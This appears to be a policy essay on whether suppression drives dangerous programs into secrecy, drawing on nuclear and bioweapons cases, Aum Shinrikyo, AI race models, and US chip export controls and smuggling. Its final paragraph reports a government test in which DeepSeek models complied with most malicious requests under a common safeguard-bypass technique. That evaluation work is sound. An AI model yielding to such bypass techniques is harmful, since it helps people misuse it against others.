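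Without the pressure, Taiwan would probably have bought a reprocessing plant in the 1970s and soon been within months of a bomb. It is less clear whether it would have gone further, given the CIA's doubts in 1972. The case provides little evidence about whether secret work is less careful, since Burr's record describes no accident.

### Libya and South Africa

Libya gave up its secret nuclear program in December 2003. The country had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975 but had secretly bought enrichment equipment and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Secret talks with Britain and the United States began in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was starting. That October, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made denial pointless. After Muammar Gaddafi's government announced its decision to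 surrender the program, American, British and IAEA experts soon removed or secured the most important equipment.

Gaddafi had wanted to escape economic sanctions for years, and he had just watched the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. Both probably mattered, but nobody can say with confidence how much each one did. The decision was also easier because he was giving up very little. Libya had spent heavily on equipment that its engineers could not yet make work.

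In 2011 rebels killed Gaddafi after months of NATO air strikes on his forces. Other governments could easily conclude that he would have survived if he had had a nuclear weapon, and a leader who believes that will be harder to persuade to give up a nuclear program. Miller (2019) recommends giving governments prompt and meaningful relief from sanctions once they agree to a bargain, but trade would not reassure a leader who fears being overthrown.

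Among these cases, pressure failed most clearly in South Africa. From the mid-1970s, the United States and other countries pressed it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards on all its nuclear sites. In 1977, satellites revealed a test site in the Kalahari desert. South Africa called off a planned test but continued the program and built six bombs. The government dismantled them as apartheid was ending, joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed the program in 1993.

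South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, told American leaders in 1981 that his country had growing nuclear capacities, according to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear*, but the United States had little concrete information. South Africa was also already isolated because of apartheid, so its leaders had less to lose than Taiwan's and little reason to believe that giving up the bomb would end the sanctions.

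South Africa's leaders gave up their nuclear weapons when the threats they had built them against were receding and they expected to hand over power. Sanctions over apartheid may have hastened that change, but the pressure aimed at the nuclear program did not stop them from building the bombs.

### How often hidden programs succeed

The political scientist Vipin Narang counts 29 states that made some effort towards nuclear weapons, 19 that tried to build them and 10 that succeeded. In his book *Seeking the Bomb* he sorts them by how they went about it:

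| Strategy | What it means | States | Obtained a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | A major power builds as fast as it can because nobody is able to stop it | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | 6 of 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit | A weaker state builds while a major power tolerates or protects the effort | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | 3 of 3 |
| Hiding | A state tries to finish a weapon before anyone who would stop it finds out | Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan (until 1979), South Africa, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan, Yugoslavia | 1 of 10 |
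| Hedging | A state acquires some of the means but deliberately stops short | Japan, Sweden, Brazil and others | None, by definition |

Switzer (2024) notes in a review, *Seeking The Bomb*, that only South Africa succeeded among the ten that hid their programs. Pakistan appears twice because it hid its program at first and finished its bomb later, when the United States wanted its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Narang thinks that having to hide makes a program inefficient and gives other governments time to find it, according to IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017).

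But secrecy alone cannot explain the difference between the rows. The United States hid the Manhattan Project from almost everyone and finished it in about three years. Israel secretly began building a reactor and a reprocessing plant in the late 1950s, and American intelligence took a few years to learn of the weapons program. North Korea started work on its reactor in 1980. Miller writes that American intelligence noticed the reactor in 1982 but was not convinced that it was for weapons until 1989. By the time the United States had organised international action in 1992, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

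Four of twelve covert programs succeeded if Israel and North Korea are included and Pakistan's eventual bomb counts as a success. The choice between one in ten and one in three depends on whether states with a tolerant protector belong in the count. For a state that a stronger power is willing and able to stop, one in ten is the better guide. It is still a loose estimate, because one success in ten cases is statistically compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

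Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, uses a narrower definition and finds a similar pattern. He counts seventeen projects in which the highest political leaders had clearly committed to producing a bomb. All seven that began before about 1970 succeeded, in an average of seven years. Three of the ten that began later succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average.

His explanation gives pressure much less credit than Narang's does. He points out that inspections and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s, yet projects had already been slowing down for two decades. He blames leaders in states with weak institutions, who overruled their scientists and promoted loyalists, and he regards Iraq's program after 1981 as a prime example. If he is right, many of these projects would have failed without outside pressure, and we can learn little from them about how secrecy affects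 a well-run program. But his explanation doesn't fit Taiwan and South Korea well. Both had capable engineers, and both stopped because the United States threatened to withdraw things they needed.

### Programs that never began

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, thinks sanctions' poor reputation as a way of stopping nuclear programs is misleading. He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, American sanctions have deterred states from starting programs, though they have failed to halt those already under way. He bases this on a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new collection of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

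The argument depends on a selection effect, meaning that the cases people can observe differ systematically from the ones they can't. A government that relies on American trade or protection has a lot to lose, so it decides against a weapons program before anyone has to punish it. Isolated governments have less to lose and go ahead, so sanctions fall almost entirely on the governments least likely to give in.

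Suppose twenty governments want a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States, and the threat of sanctions keeps them from starting. The other five start anyway, and sanctions make one of them stop. A researcher who looks only at the sanctions imposed will find that they worked in one case out of five, although the policy prevented or ended sixteen programs out of twenty. The researcher will also put the rate of displacement at four in five, when it is four in twenty.

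Taiwan is consistent with this. It was highly dependent, but it began its program in the 1960s, before the threat was credible. A government in the same position twenty years later might never have started a program, leaving no case to study.

It is hard to show that the fifteen really wanted a bomb. States that depend on the United States are often under its military protection too, so they have less need of nuclear weapons. Hymans adds that the bomb is useless for almost all military purposes, so most leaders who go without one are not tempted to build it. Either explanation would account for the absence of programs as well as sanctions do. Miller's statistics can narrow the possibilities, but some of the restraint he attributes to sanctions probably had other causes. Shaw (2022) objects in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* that Narang's study leaves out the states that never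 seriously considered nuclear weapons, which are most of the world, so the study can't settle the matter.

Shaw also reads a generation of research as showing mainly that nothing stops a state determined to get the bomb. This is hard to test because people tend to judge a state's determination by whether it got the bomb. Taiwan pursued the means to build a weapon for two decades and repeatedly broke its promises to its protector, the United States. That would have looked like determination if Taiwan had succeeded.

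### Programs that nobody found

Missing cases can also make suppression look better than it is. South Africa's success in building bombs secretly is known because its government chose to disclose it. If the government had destroyed the bombs and said nothing, historians might now list South Africa as a suspected program with an unknown result, and Narang's count of successful hiders could be zero.

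One undiscovered success would raise his rate from one in ten to two in eleven, or 18 percent, while three undiscovered failures would lower it to one in thirteen, or 8 percent. We can only guess at the number of either, but undiscovered failures probably outnumber undiscovered successes, because a government that finishes a bomb usually wants its enemies to know eventually.

There is better evidence that part of a program can escape notice. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer whose research Miller cites, found that most countries that developed uranium centrifuges on their own did so undetected. A centrifuge plant needs no reactor and gives off almost no technical signs that outsiders can detect. American analysts missed Iraq's enrichment work in the 1980s partly because they assumed Iraq would need a large reactor. Narang himself told MIT News that hiders "are getting smarter", and he expects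 hiding to become more common.

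## What secrecy does to the speed and care of dangerous work

Most of the states that hid a nuclear program never got a weapon, and secrecy probably caused some of those failures. In the earlier arithmetic, hiding a project can raise c′, the chance of catastrophe if it succeeds, while lowering r′, the chance that it succeeds at all. Both effects often occur because scientists who aren't allowed to talk to the people next door lose help that would speed up their work and criticism that would catch their mistakes.

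### Tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she concludes that a lack of know-how holds weapons programs back more than a lack of materials, equipment or scientific papers. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* reproduces long passages of the book.

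Papers and protocols record only part of what a laboratory's staff know. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, or skill that people can't fully write down and so pass on by working together. Riding a bicycle is the classic example. Large projects also depend on what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls communal knowledge, which the members of a team hold together, though none of them has all of it. Both kinds fade when people stop practising or the team breaks up. To spread them, a program needs people who work close together, talk informally and move between units.

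Managers of a covert program have reason to restrict communication among its staff, since anyone who understands the whole program could expose it. Soviet officials decided against direct links between the parts of their biological weapons program so that nobody would know too much. This led to what the book calls "many scale-up nightmares" when work passed from the laboratory to production. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson 2025) draws on interviews with more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists. Their managers told new recruits not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, which the recruits found odd because science depends on such talk.

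Leaders of the Soviet and Iraqi programs, and of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, made matters worse by punishing failure severely, which led staff to fake results. Faked results are the clearest example of a problem that makes work both slower and less careful. A laboratory that reports a failed experiment as a success can't fix what went wrong, and if the experiment was testing a precaution, everyone will go on relying on one that doesn't work.

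The passages from the book give these estimates of what five programs spent and achieved:

| Program | Duration | Estimated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Weapons from familiar agents, but only exploratory work on engineered ones |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal that did not meet military requirements |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
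| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Nothing that worked |

The American program also disappointed its sponsors, even though it was lawful. The table therefore shows that biological weapons are hard to make, but we can't use it to measure how much harder secrecy makes them. The four covert programs had other problems besides secrecy, such as dictators who meddled in the science or a shortage of experts. By the 1960s, when no treaty yet banned possession, the Soviet program had achieved about as much as the American one, although it had started twenty years earlier. Stalin's purges and Lysenko's false genetics explain much of its slow progress.

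Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that covertness is only one of several causes. She discusses her book with four reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). One of them, Jacques Hymans, asks how the Soviet program accomplished anything if its structure was as bad as she describes, and suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow. She answers that a few able directors overcame the obstacles, but that fragmentation kept their successes from spreading. Scientists in South Africa had plenty of freedom from political control, and the program's director used it to enrich himself, a kind of theft that must be easier when the accounts are secret.

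She writes in the roundtable that the Biological Weapons Convention drove every remaining or later program underground. Most analysts count this against the treaty because hidden programs are harder to detect, but she counts it partly in the treaty's favour because secrecy tends to make a program badly organised and its science poor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) had already argued in an article, also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, that hiding restricts the spread of knowledge within a program. She gives the treaty too much credit in the Soviet case, since that program had been secret since 1928. But secrecy has this effect whoever caused it, and she would use it deliberately. Inspections, or even the fear of them, make people stop experiments, hide documents and move equipment, and with each interruption the program loses know-how that nobody wrote down.

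Some secret projects, such as the Manhattan Project, avoid most of these drawbacks. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, credits Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, with keeping bureaucracy to a minimum and getting its separate parts to work together. Keeping information from outsiders hampers a laboratory much less than keeping its staff from sharing information with each other. A government that controls its territory and trusts its staff can often manage with only the first restriction, but operators who fear informers need both.

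The inequality r × c also counts only the danger from projects that succeed. Hymans points out that the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been different, at a time when, by the book's own account, the Soviet anthrax weapon was years from large-scale testing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an agent still in development is not yet a weapon. That definition is fair, but a program can kill a great many people without ever delivering a usable weapon. Slowing such a program may even lengthen the period in which accidents can happen. For work like this, the inequality therefore gives secrecy too much credit.

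### Aum Shinrikyo

The most extensive biological weapons program known outside any government was Aum Shinrikyo's, and the cult also made chemical weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security, draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises the findings on biological weapons. The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and had spent millions of dollars on weapons, and Asahara had come to believe the cult should hasten the end of the world.

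The case shows what hidden work by a private group can look like. It provides no evidence about displacement, because nobody could have run such a program openly.

The biological program failed at every stage. The cult released its preparations at several places in and around Tokyo, but no one seems to have fallen ill. Secrecy was part of the reason. The cult did not order strains from legitimate collections because the police might have traced the purchase after an attack, and Bleek thinks the program most likely failed because the cult never obtained a dangerous strain. The man in charge of the work had studied viruses and lacked practical skill with bacteria, and he could hardly have asked an outside specialist for help. According to a review in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, the cult also lost some of its know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

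The members were also very careless. One slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned. Others breathed in what they were spraying, and the cult released one batch from the roof of its own building in a residential neighbourhood. The material was apparently harmless, so they were not hurt. Bleek thinks that if the cult had been able to make a potent agent, it would almost certainly have exposed its own members to it.

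So in the biological program c′ was probably very high and r′ was close to zero. Secrecy doesn't explain all of this. Members of the same cult travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for the design of an earthquake machine, and Bleek attributes the cult's failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. A more competent group might have hidden just as well and been more careful.

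The chemical program got further, and by mid-1994 the cult had killed people in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin. At the launch of the 2011 study, Danzig attributed the difference to skill. He said biological work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a properly trained person can do chemical work from written instructions (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, secrecy's inefficiency protects the public much more from some technologies than others, and most from those that people have to learn by working beside an expert.

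Aum's program stayed hidden for about five years, although the cult did not hide it well. Neighbours complained about the smell from the rooftop release in 1993, but police did not test the samples they collected until after the Tokyo subway attack. In January 1995 the American analyst Kyle Olson judged that the Matsumoto attack had been a rehearsal and that the next attack would be in the Tokyo subway. According to a US Senate staff report reproduced by FAS, other commentators had also hinted at Aum's involvement, but incontrovertible evidence came only after the arrests.

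### Haste before a raid

On 18 March 1995 Asahara learned that the police were likely to raid the cult, and he ordered his followers to prepare sarin for an attack on Tokyo. They released it on subway trains during the morning rush hour two days later, and the police raids began on 22 March. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the source for these dates, puts the deaths at thirteen and suggests that the attack was probably meant to cause chaos and avert the raid. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) reports just under 3,800 injured, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment.

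The cult had feared a raid once before and reacted differently. In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in buying land for a new compound, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant there. According to a senior member, the leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not revive the biological work until 1992. The same fear set the cult back well over a year in the first case and led to a mass attack in 1995. The cult's growing taste for violence partly explains the difference, but it also had no working weapon in 1990, and by 1995 it had one that it had already used.

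Pressure on a group that is close to success can lead it to act sooner and recklessly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group could kill 10 people now or 100 if it prepared for another year. If it thinks it has a 90 percent chance of being left alone for that year, it expects to kill 90 people by waiting, so it waits. If pressure lowers its estimate to 5 percent, it expects to kill only 5 by waiting, so it attacks now. The pressure has caused an immediate attack but reduced the expected number of deaths from 90 to 10.

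Something like this may be true of Aum. Its leaders meant to kill on a far larger scale, but they had only two days to make the sarin and plan its release. More time would probably have made the attack deadlier, though they might not have overcome their incompetence, and the police might have caught them later without warning. A raid in 1993, or one in 1995 that the cult had not heard about, would have been better than either a rushed attack or a delayed one. Bleek draws a similar lesson from the cult's earlier crimes, which included the murder of a lawyer and his family. The lack of consequences emboldened the cult, so an early and firm response to lesser crimes might have prevented the greater ones.

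### A race between developers who cut corners

People doing dangerous work may hurry because they fear a rival as well as a raid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Surprisingly, the danger in the model can grow when the teams know more about one another, which seems to favour secrecy.

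Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI fails, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

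With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows either team's capability. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10 percent risk of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by about 5 points. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

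Now suppose both teams can see everything and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with a level just under 0.2, and would rather take that gamble than lose. Because the leader knows how close its rival is, it cuts its own safety to 0.3. The rival could then overtake it only by taking no precautions at all, which would make disaster certain, so the rival gives up. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

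In the middle case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful, and since the strongest always wins, the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
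|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their models constantly, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. In that comparison, openness does harm when enmity is high and skill matters a great deal, but it helps in the third row, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill.

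The number of teams often matters more than what they know. Suppose a ban ends three of five declared projects and drives the other two into secrecy, where each knows only its own capability. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster falls from 67 percent to 33 percent. This assumes that hiding does nothing else to make a team careless, and the evidence from weapons programs gives some reason to doubt that. It also assumes that some team always finishes, which is too pessimistic about a ban. (Where skill matters very much and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can even lower the risk, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak.)

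Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a team's position in a race drives its choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, with three levels of private risk. According to its title, falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. Suppression that only delays a project could have the same effect if its rivals keep going.

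### When openness makes restraint possible

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance, while a disaster caused by either would hurt both. It finds that the firms may race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The last finding is intuitive, because a firm can safely hold back while it sees its rival holding back, and can speed up again if the rival does. If it can't see what its rival is doing, it has to guess, and guessing wrong may mean losing.

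The two models disagree less than they seem to. Secrecy may help when developers are bitter rivals with no way to bargain, because seeing a competitor close behind makes them take fewer precautions. But if they could agree to slow down, secrecy leaves them no way to keep the agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and they recommend agreements as a way out of the race their model describes.

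A halt agreement depends on verification, because each government has to believe that the others are complying. One suspected covert project could weaken that belief, even if the project is incompetent and years from success. In 2003, Iraq's neighbours and enemies were alarmed by a weapons program that no longer existed. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy even without a ban, and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Any assessment of secrecy under a ban should therefore compare it with the secrecy that rivals would adopt on their own.

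Neither model quite describes a covert laboratory, because both deal with secrecy between competitors and a covert laboratory hides mainly from the authorities. It might still follow its declared rivals through their published results while they know nothing about it. Only the covert laboratory would then feel the pressure of a close race.

### What carries over to AI

Secrecy probably slows AI work less than it slowed biological weapons programs. Many of the delays in those programs came from living organisms, which behave unpredictably, change when production expands and react to small differences between sites. Software does not have these problems, because a team can copy a program or trained model exactly and expect it to behave much the same in another building. A covert AI project that started from published methods or a copied model could also use a great deal of other people's work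 without having to meet them.

A hidden AI project would not learn everything it needs from published papers. Training a large model for the first time also takes experience, such as knowing why a run has gone wrong and whether to stop it. A hidden project would have trouble hiring people with that experience, but it could put a few dozen of them in one building and let them talk freely, as Los Alamos did. AI tools that write and repair code could also supply some of the skill it lacked. If so, r′ for AI is closer to r than it was for biological weapons, except where a project needs more specialised chips than it can get. Limited access to chips would then have to cause most of the delay that fragile microbes and scarce expertise caused in the older cases.

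Secrecy's effects on care should carry over to AI more fully than its effects on speed, because they depend more on people than on materials. Staff who fear punishment will hide a worrying test result in an AI laboratory as readily as in a biological one. Compartments could keep the people who test a model from learning how their colleagues trained it. A covert project would also lose outside criticism, though this would reduce care less if declared AI companies receive little criticism themselves.

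Haste may be more dangerous in AI than it was in Aum's Tokyo attack, which probably did less damage than one the group had more time to prepare. A developer that expects to be shut down might rush to finish its training run and skip the safety tests, and the resulting system could cause a disaster just as large as one that came later. Enforcers would do best to act before a project is close to success, or without warning if it already is. That is difficult for a democracy, which has to debate a ban in public, and the developers closest to finishing would gain the most from the delay.

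## American chip controls and the smuggling that followed

A covert AI project needs specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China. These controls are the largest coercive measure any government has yet applied to AI developers. They led to large-scale smuggling, which hid part of China's chip supply, but the companies that use the chips have mostly kept publishing their work.

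### What the controls restrict

Exporters need a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of this period they had little hope of getting one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, has changed the rules repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips begin |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens them and extends their scope |
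| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration says in May it will not enforce |
| April 2025 | Exporters need a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip itself |
| December 2025 | The United States allows sales of the more powerful H200 |
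| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of chips abroad and requires licences for five more countries |

The controls differ from the bans that AI's critics propose because they are meant to hold back only one country's developers. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the November rule aims to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Training such models and selling the banned chips both remain legal in China, so a Chinese developer has little to fear from the police at home, unlike a laboratory that defied its own government's ban.

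Until November, Chinese companies could also legally rent banned chips in other countries, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was based in China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials were studying these rentals by August, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold.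 Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS now also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

### How many chips got through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) into China through 2025. One H100e is the computing power of one H100 chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power for training and running AI. The low estimate would be about a fifth, and the high estimate more than half.

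Epoch AI reached these figures in two ways. It first listed twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, involving allegedly diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total, one involving employees of the American server maker Super Micro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It guessed that reporters and investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, partly because authorities detect similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent for this share, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The resulting median was 530,000 H100e.

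The second method started from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The median estimate was 700,000. Epoch AI combined the results of the two methods to produce its final estimate.

The blended range is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates narrows the range, but that is justified only if their errors are largely independent, and both methods rely on some of the same press reports. The Megaspeed case may also be weaker than it looked. Nvidia's inspectors failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in late 2025, but Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them. If so, about two fifths of the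 alleged total disappears. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing, so its estimate would fall by less than that.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000. The similarity is only modest support for these estimates, because Epoch AI took much of its black market method from CNAS.

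*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher figure for a later date. It says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be enough power for about a million H100s. If many of the chips are newer, their total computing power would be greater than that of a million H100s. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to subscribers, so outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

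The public part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese servers as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records a server's destination, while China records where it was made, so a server that passes through a third country can appear in China's figure but not in Taiwan's. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may legally sell to China. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers do.

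### Enforcement and the Senate hearing

Smugglers faced little risk in the first few years. According to CNAS, three reported cases likely made about $140 million in profit, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. The trade soon became public. Three American news organisations had documented it by the end of 2024, about two years after the controls began, although its size is still unclear.

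Prosecutors brought their largest case in March 2026, when they charged a co-founder of Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. A company in Bangkok had reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. As Grunewald points out, those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. In Singapore, the head of another cloud company, Aperia, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

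Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports his testimony that Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when Megaspeed would not let visiting staff inspect servers still in their boxes. Nvidia then stopped shipping to Megaspeed. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

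*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has since authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Companies are already reacting. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put loans for related data centres on hold.

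### How much of the trade moved into hiding

The smuggling is a clear example of displacement. Nobody had reason to smuggle Nvidia chips into China before the controls, so the secrecy must be a result of them. The share of the suppressed trade that continued in secret is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many chips China would otherwise have bought.

A rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures suggests that smuggling replaced about a fifth of the compute that the controls denied China. The figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that China had obtained about 1.2 million by legal purchase or domestic production. If China would have had 20 percent of the world's compute without the controls, which is close to its share of Nvidia's data centre sales before the controls began, it would have had 4.4 million H100e, so the controls denied it 3.2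 million. Using Epoch AI's low and high estimates instead, smuggling replaced between a tenth and a half of the compute denied.

If China would have bought less without the controls, smuggling would have replaced a much larger share of what they denied it. With 10 percent of the world's compute, China would have had 2.2 million H100e, and smuggling would have replaced about two thirds of what it was denied. These figures exclude rented chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

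### Whether the developers went underground

The companies that trained models on these chips stayed in public view. In July 2026 Moonshot released the full Kimi K3 system, including its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that anyone with enough hardware could run it. In August Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). Over the previous year Chinese models had accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

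The controls may even have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models. A company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can still win users by letting them run its models on their own machines. But publishing also helps a newcomer compete with better-known rivals, so Chinese companies might well have published them anyway.

Some developers do seem to hide their hardware. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, outsiders can download and test the company's model but can't find out from the company how much compute it has. Access to a released model matters more for judging how dangerous it is, but information about the chips matters more for predicting what the developer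 could build next or checking that it had stopped.

The Chinese government is now taking more control over what companies release. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes almost automatic licences for companies that publish their technology, and an exemption for anything already public. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration for open release by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

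So far this is a system of permission, and the releases continue. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's leaders want both openness and control and have not settled how to balance them. If they close the models off, American pressure will be only one possible reason. The ministry says it wants to keep hacking tools away from hostile groups, and governments often want to keep valuable technology from rivals, as the United States does with its chips.

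### Safety testing in China

Evidence from 2025 suggests that Chinese developers took fewer precautions than the most careful American ones. That September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, reported on how DeepSeek's models responded to a common technique for getting round safeguards. The most secure of them complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The department also runs the chip controls and may have an interest in making DeepSeek look bad, but DeepSeek had published the models' weights, so anyone could repeat the test.

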